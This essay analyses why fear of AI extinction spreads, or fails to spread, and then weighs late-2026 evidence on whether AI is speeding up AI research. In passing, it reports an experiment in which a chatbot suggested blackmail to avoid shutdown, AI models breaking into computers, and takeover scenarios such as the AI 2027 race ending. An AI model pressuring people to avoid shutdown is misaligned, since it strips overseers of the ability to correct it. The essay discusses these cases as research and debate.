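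Some of their reassurance is also out of date. In March 2025 they argued that a language model was very unlikely to find nuclear launch codes in its training text. But an AI system that can break into computers, as two OpenAI models did in 2026, doesn't need to have read a secret in advance to obtain it. In their terms, the break-in is an intrinsic reason to worry more.

Older research on risk offers an explanation that doesn't depend on Hollywood films. In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2010) explains that people react to hazards along two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is strongest when a hazard seems catastrophic and outside their control, like a nuclear accident. Unfamiliarity is strongest when a hazard is new and hard to detect. An AI takeover would presumably rate high on both. Climate change seems gradual and familiar to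 many people, so they dread it less.

### The singularity as a secular apocalypse

Another explanation is that the story follows a familiar pattern. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compares it with religious prophecies of the end of the world. Thelot finds six stages in most of them: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, people start with frail bodies and limited minds, and prophets promise that superintelligence will free them. Job losses and upheaval follow, then the danger of a misaligned machine. Finally, researchers solve the alignment problem and an age of abundance begins.

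Kurzweil fits this pattern well because he promises an end to illness and a merger of people and machines. The pessimists fit it less well because many of them expect no rescue. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, almost everyone dies and nobody is redeemed. Thelot gets all six stages by combining the optimists' paradise with the pessimists' disaster.

Thelot infers from the likeness that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as an expression of ancient fears. This doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples of a secular rescue is a group of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. A warning about a real asteroid would also resemble a prophecy, and the sensible response would be to measure the asteroid's orbit.

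Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to give little weight to someone who announces that the end is near without offering evidence. But no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. A forecast based on measured trends also has to be judged on those measurements, not on the failure of forecasts based on scripture.

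*Big bang, low bar* discusses a Washington Post article that quoted critics as saying that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". One way to test this comparison is to look at how forecasters respond when their predictions fail. Moving the predicted date proves little, because prophets also do that when their predictions fail. Kokotajlo's group did something more useful by publishing numerical predictions in advance and then grading them, including the ones that were wrong.

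The story's likeness to religion can help explain why people accept it on thin evidence or find it easy to remember. Thelot's question about who gets to be saved is a good one, though it doesn't depend on the religious comparison. If only a rich minority can afford the benefits of superintelligence, or if a few companies choose its values, power becomes concentrated even when the technology works as intended.

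### Views that campaigners bought

Campaigners pay people to tell the story, which they shouldn't have to do if it is so attractive. In April 2026, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described how AI safety groups were recruiting online video makers. ControlAI, a British non-profit, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

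Most of that difference must come from the audiences the creators already had. This counts somewhat against the charisma thesis, since a threat that fascinated people by itself should have drawn more than 8,000 views, though small channels tend to get few views whatever their subject. A better test would compare the sponsored episodes with other episodes on the same channels.

An example from Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, comes closer to a fair comparison. His video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The channel and the video were the same, so the new title probably accounts for much of the increase in views. But this is a single case reported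 by the person who benefited, and YouTube's recommendations could have changed for other reasons.

The word "murder" makes the chatbot sound more like Skynet, but it has nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told an audience of video makers that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" means nothing to most people. He gets strangers interested by telling them he thinks everyone might die. If his experience is typical, the catastrophe attracts people, and they hardly notice the argument about accelerating research.

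Money also helps to explain the story's success with officials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, now plans to spend $100,000 a month on media projects. Their opponents also pay for influence, through political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and others. The amount of talk about extinction is therefore a poor measure of the story's own appeal.

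### A finite pool of worry, or of attention

The second half of the charisma thesis is that worry about Skynet uses up worry that people need for other things. Agar and Vilaça take this from Elke Weber, who suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry". In one experiment, she and her colleagues asked farmers in Argentina to make the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. The farmers rated their worry about several risks from 0 to 10. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

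Agar and Vilaça fear that climate change will lose out in the same way. They write that climate change mostly seems to mean odd weather and bumpy flights to people in rich countries, while the poor suffer the worst effects.

But the sentence they quote from Elke Weber to support the finite pool is about attention, which she discusses separately from worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the sudden arrival of Covid as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier poster by Sisco (2020) put it as "worry begets worry". The 2023 team, which included Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

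Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, found much the same in Britain. They surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and saw little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Even in the first months of the pandemic, respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Polls also give no sign that AI has displaced older fears. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about possible causes of human extinction, at least four others concerned more people than AI did. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent climate change.

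Agar and Vilaça's remedy is "imagination insurance". Before a travel insurer sets a price, it has to list everything that could go wrong on a holiday, mostly boring things such as lost luggage. Agar and Vilaça want humanity to make a similar list of possible causes of extinction, drawing on ideas from cultures whose stories Hollywood doesn't tell. When Agar visited Tonga in 2019, he was impressed by how differently people there thought about the future.

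A list like this could reveal neglected dangers, but someone would still have to estimate their probabilities to know how much to worry about each one. Agar and Vilaça leave that for later. If attention is limited, a longer list would also leave less of it for each danger until someone made those estimates.

### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

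Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

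Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
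|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

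The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings for six of the seven immediate risks also rose, one of them significantly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. This looks more like Sisco's "worry begets worry" than like a finite pool of worry.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi describe the results for impact as mixed. The larger Study 3 found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, judging by its published figures. Chance is therefore unlikely to have hidden a fall as large as Study 2's.

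Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. This is surprising if they took "existential" literally, since the end of humanity would be worse than an immediate harm such as misinformation. Perhaps the scale was too short to show the difference.

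The experiments are limited evidence on the wider argument, because reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from seeing years of news coverage. People can also rate every danger 8 out of 10, so ratings don't capture the competition for limited space on a front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, sign a petition or support policies, but their published test of distraction uses only the three kinds of rating. It also compares some AI risks with others, so it can't show whether stories about AI takeover draw attention away from climate change.

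Hoes summarized the findings with appropriate caution in a University of Zurich press release, saying that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

### Whether institutions are distracted

Critics can reply that ordinary people's worries were never the main issue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulation. Attention seems to be more limited than worry, so one would expect to find displacement in these areas.

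*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril's organisation. It objects to reasoning that multiplies even a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, which makes any present harm, such as a violation of someone's rights, look trivial. The paper points out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship that placed a policy adviser with one of the four senators who later led the US Senate's work on AI.

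The arithmetic doesn't depend on future generations, though. A 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh most other problems. Loi and colleagues object more convincingly that such probabilities are personal judgements, collected by asking experts about something that has never happened. That raises the question of whether 1 per cent is a reasonable figure, which objecting to the multiplication can't answer.

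Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also show that the idea has spread into politics. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. In California, the campaign group that had organised the warning helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies legally liable. The governor vetoed it.

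These examples show that extinction gained a place on the agenda. To show that it displaced other issues, critics would also have to identify something that lost its place, such as a discrimination bill that legislators dropped for lack of time. Donors who gave $336 million to AI safety might otherwise have spent it on causes unrelated to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment boom and the fear of extinction, in which case the fear needn't have caused the boom.

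### Why fear of extinction rarely becomes action

Agar and Vilaça think people worry too much about superintelligence. If so, one might expect large protests against it, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who believe the extinction risk is real, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warning the public about it has failed to build a movement. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who want more public pressure for AI regulation.

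They name three psychological barriers:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make them defend their existing view of the world, so they play down or reject the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, which few would guess. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, even if its dated plot wins some press coverage.
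- People engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The first barrier and the charisma thesis both start from the prospect of everyone dying, which may attract people's attention and then make them look away. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has yet shown any of these barriers at work in the case of AI. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did mobilise people, and they answer that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but it also means that fear of death doesn't always prevent action.

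Trippenbach and colleagues begin with evidence from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, apart from a small peak when prominent scientists and executives signed the May 2023 warning. News of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots had a much larger effect. In August 2025 searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers admit that search data are a rough guide. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone may never type "AI extinction".

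They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time seeing four randomly chosen messages and picking the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a danger from misuse, did better than messages about extinction in general.

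This method measures only relative appeal, so the theme in first place might move very few people, and the one in last place might still move some. It also didn't test whether people would act on a message, since nobody had to sign anything. Three messages are a small sample of what one could say on a subject, and a single unpopular message lowered the overall score for mental health. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the winning message may therefore not produce a movement.

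Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to win rules that would also help against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They concede that such a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. But if it worked, public concern about present harms would help reduce the risk of extinction, which is almost the reverse of the distraction critics fear.

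### Awareness, worry and priority

By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

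ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, speaks of a "massive awareness gap", but only about 2 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had no opinion on whether AI threatens human survival. They may not have thought about it before they were asked, but the result suggests that few people find the idea too strange to consider.

How much worry people report also depends on the wording of the question and the alternatives it offers. In March 2026, 41 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84 per cent for misinformation and 76 per cent for government surveillance. That question covered all technology, so the gap between 41 and 73 per cent doesn't measure how much opinion changed in six months. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose between two dangers, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans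 using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. Both groups have had the same *Terminator* films for decades, so the films can't explain why only liberals became more worried. New evidence can't easily explain it either, unless the two groups saw different news or trusted it differently, so politics is a more likely cause.

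People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may still not treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

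The headline's "don't care" is too harsh. People may care a great deal about extinction but think that politicians can't prevent it, or that this month's rent is more urgent. Some may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without really believing it.

Voters support action that takes little effort on their part. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Politicians can ignore such views fairly safely as long as few people base their vote on them.

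Jain expects public opinion to change quickly once people feel the effects of AI themselves, but his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis. In a fast takeoff, a crisis would be a poor warning because people might have only months to respond. Their response might also be too limited. Elke Weber found that farmers who worried about climate change typically took one precaution, such as irrigating their fields, and then stopped, apparently because it made them feel safer. If voters behave the same way, a government could calm them with a single popular measure, such as banning chatbots for children, without addressing the more serious dangers.

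## The dispute of autumn 2026 over whether AI is speeding up its own development

The first two steps of the chain are that AI automates AI research and that progress accelerates as a result. In autumn 2026 people could argue about both using figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published from their own research teams, and estimates and tests from the evaluators METR and Epoch AI. These figures measure different things, and people often treat a measure of how much work AI does as a measure of how fast AI improves.

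### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* This supports the first step, but it doesn't measure how much faster research became. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if AI does many jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

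OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company told Fortune its agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. But OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

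A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared in November and used a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents finish without help. In October, agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

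These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. As agents improve, people probably give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the 46 per cent figure for delegated tasks does not mean that agents do 46 per cent of the research.

AI did much better on METR's own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reported that the length of task AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached task lengths of up to 27 hours. At OpenAI, agents were still failing slightly more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. The most likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks have checkable answers, while a job inside a company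 depends on unwritten knowledge and other people's code.

Spending on AI is an even weaker measure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The company's willingness to pay this much is some evidence that the agents are useful, but it doesn't show what the company got for the money.

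In October, Epoch AI tested models on the inventive part of research, and they failed to match a training method that people had recently found. This is a single test, but it suggests that the first step was still incomplete because models fell short at coming up with good ideas.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence for the second step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

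METR based its published estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared growth in the score since October 2025 with growth over the previous year and a half. The answer depends a good deal on the method:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
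| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

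AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's conclusion was narrower because it covered only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that nobody knows how well METR's conclusion applies to more complex work.

Faster progress supports the second step only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, the same figure the AI Futures Project uses.

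The guess about AI's share is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying on Anthropic's but not as good as seeing the data.

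METR has at least been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and badly framed. The public version of the August report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the same material that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

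The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. On METR's central figures, AI by itself would bring progress to only 1.8 times the old rate, so her conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "because of AI".

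Cotra also works out how much faster the researchers must have become. AI capability depends on software and training compute. Suppose each has contributed half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace. For total progress to double, software must then improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Better software requires labour and experiments. If these matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

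Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, but METR had already warned that such self-reports are unreliable. The calculation also implies severe bottlenecks, since Anthropic would have needed roughly ten times the research labour to double its progress.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November, where a lower number means better prediction, show a sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it fell further in the six months after February 2026 than in the three years before. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

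This doesn't mean that OpenAI's AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. Those gains can be larger than Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that o3 scored 149 on the capability index, 22 points above GPT-4o, though the two models have roughly the same loss.

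The capability indexes that METR checked show no matching bend. In a note on 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with a much better base could then gain less than expected on tests where models reason at length. Until someone confirms this hypothesis, the loss curve is good evidence that one stage of training improved quickly, but weaker evidence that AI as a whole did.

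### Catching up or speeding up

Both accelerations have a rival explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may just have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's public index, the leading models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The rate for Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. If AI were compounding its own progress, one might expect the rate at the frontier to have doubled twice, but it doubled once for each company.

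This would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since OpenAI's earlier jump would already be part of the baseline. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, based on evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see.

Another reader, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Even this sceptical reading has progress speeding up, though by somewhat less than METR estimated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support one jump with no change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased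 models rule this out.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the rival explanation for OpenAI. OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then scaled up with computing power it already had. The timing fits the bend well. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

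A sceptic who accepts both explanations must assume that separate episodes of catching up happened at each company within about half a year. That is less simple than a single cause but not far-fetched, since companies do fall behind and catch up. Future data may not easily show which view is right. A one-off improvement could leave progress faster but steady. But Cotra's argument implies that even steady progress at the new pace would require AI to speed up researchers more and more, because ideas keep getting harder to find. A straight line on the graph would therefore fit both views, while a further doubling would be hard to explain as catching up.

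### Naam's case and the later data

In late September, before most of these figures came out, the novelist and futurist Ramez Naam made the fullest case against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If his measure is comparable to Eth and Davidson's r, where the threshold is 1, his estimate implies an r of about 0.1 to 0.2, well below their range of 0.5 to 2. He adds that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

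Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reduces Naam's case to four arguments: that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability would add less speed than the last, that continued progress would need exponentially more money and computing, and that there was no sign yet of acceleration.

The later data most weakened the claim that nothing had accelerated, which was a common view in September. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. After METR's assessment and the loss data, a sceptic has to dispute the cause of the acceleration or how long it will last.

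Naam's objection about short tasks is weaker than it was but still has force. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of a few hours doubled between March and October, but the commentator Theo Jaffee pointed out that OpenAI's data also showed AI couldn't yet fully automate even the smaller tasks. The objection is about how much AI can do now, so it will weaken further if the success rate keeps rising, whereas Naam's argument about diminishing returns could hold even with full automation.

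Nothing published in the autumn refutes diminishing returns. Cotra, who draws the most alarming conclusion from METR's work, relies on them when she raises her estimate of the required labour to tenfold. Naam also argues that large groups of agents are less effective than many believe. Cotra similarly says that ten people don't get ten times as much done as one, and compares the gain at Anthropic to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside.

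The argument about cost still applies, though in a changed form. Anthropic seems to have sped up without faster growth in training compute, which one wouldn't expect from Naam's argument. But companies now also spend heavily on coding agents. Udinmwen reports that by November some of OpenAI's top researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on them. A speed-up that depends on such spending can't continue for many doublings unless the agents get cheaper or revenue keeps pace.

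A weak feedback loop is also compatible with METR's result. A new tool can double the speed of research once, even if each later improvement brings a smaller gain. If Naam's estimate is right, progress would stay faster for a while, then slow again as the work got harder. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

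### Garicano and Imas on the price of progress

By mid-November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas had found that AI progress was speeding up, but they doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming. According to Smith's summary of their essay, *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

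This is a more useful objection than pointing to slow progress, because it concerns whether the second step can lead to the third. But as Eth and Davidson argued, progress still accelerates if AI increases the supply of research faster than ideas get harder to find. Garicano and Imas also had to rely on evidence from years when people did nearly all the research. Automation could reduce the extra cost if most of it came from hiring scarce researchers. It would help much less if the cost came from experiments that need more chips each time, and their pessimism would then still apply to automated research.

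### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel changed his mind in the other direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but by 13 November he expected it by 2030. His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is about to go through the same change.

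Patel argues that AI improves fastest where it can practise thousands of times and check the answers. Developers can check a new training method by seeing whether it produces a better model. Ord had written that there was very little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want a method that works, while mathematicians mostly want to understand something.

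His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented it two years earlier, because many of them already knew that its central technique, attention, helped models handle long sequences. If so, persistence and a knack for combining known ideas might have been enough to invent it, and AI has both. The example is good but selective. Nearly every discovery looks like a combination of known parts once somebody has shown which parts to combine.

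The weak point in the analogy is that training methods are harder to check than proofs. A computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation, but to check a training method, researchers have to train a model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The models' failure in Epoch AI's test fits this worry, though Patel could fairly reply that AI also failed at mathematics until shortly before it succeeded.

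Eleven days after the essay, Patel (2026) replied to readers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who used AI at work every day, said that nothing of the kind was happening there. Patel largely agreed. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he expects AI that is unusually good at the narrow job of AI research to produce successors that are better at everything. This reply is fair, and it means that slow adoption in ordinary offices is weak evidence against the first two steps of the chain, though still good evidence about how quickly the world outside the laboratories will change.

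Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since researchers have to turn vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat. Patel proposed several scores, including loss on unseen text, how quickly an AI masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Loss is the most practical, but it can miss a lot, as GPT-4o and o3 show. The relativity test would be hard to cheat, but it would give developers almost no information until a model passed it, so they couldn't use it to make steady improvements. I think these proposals only partly answer Wu's objection.

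Patel's answer on data relies on an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models on public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, which Patel counts as ordinary work for AI researchers and therefore something AI could take over. The experiment covered only the first stage of training, at small scale. It didn't test the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, which Wu was also asking about and where a badly chosen score does the most harm.

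### Why more data may not settle it

AI researchers were already divided before any of the autumn's figures existed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then at AI research. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow and how soon, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

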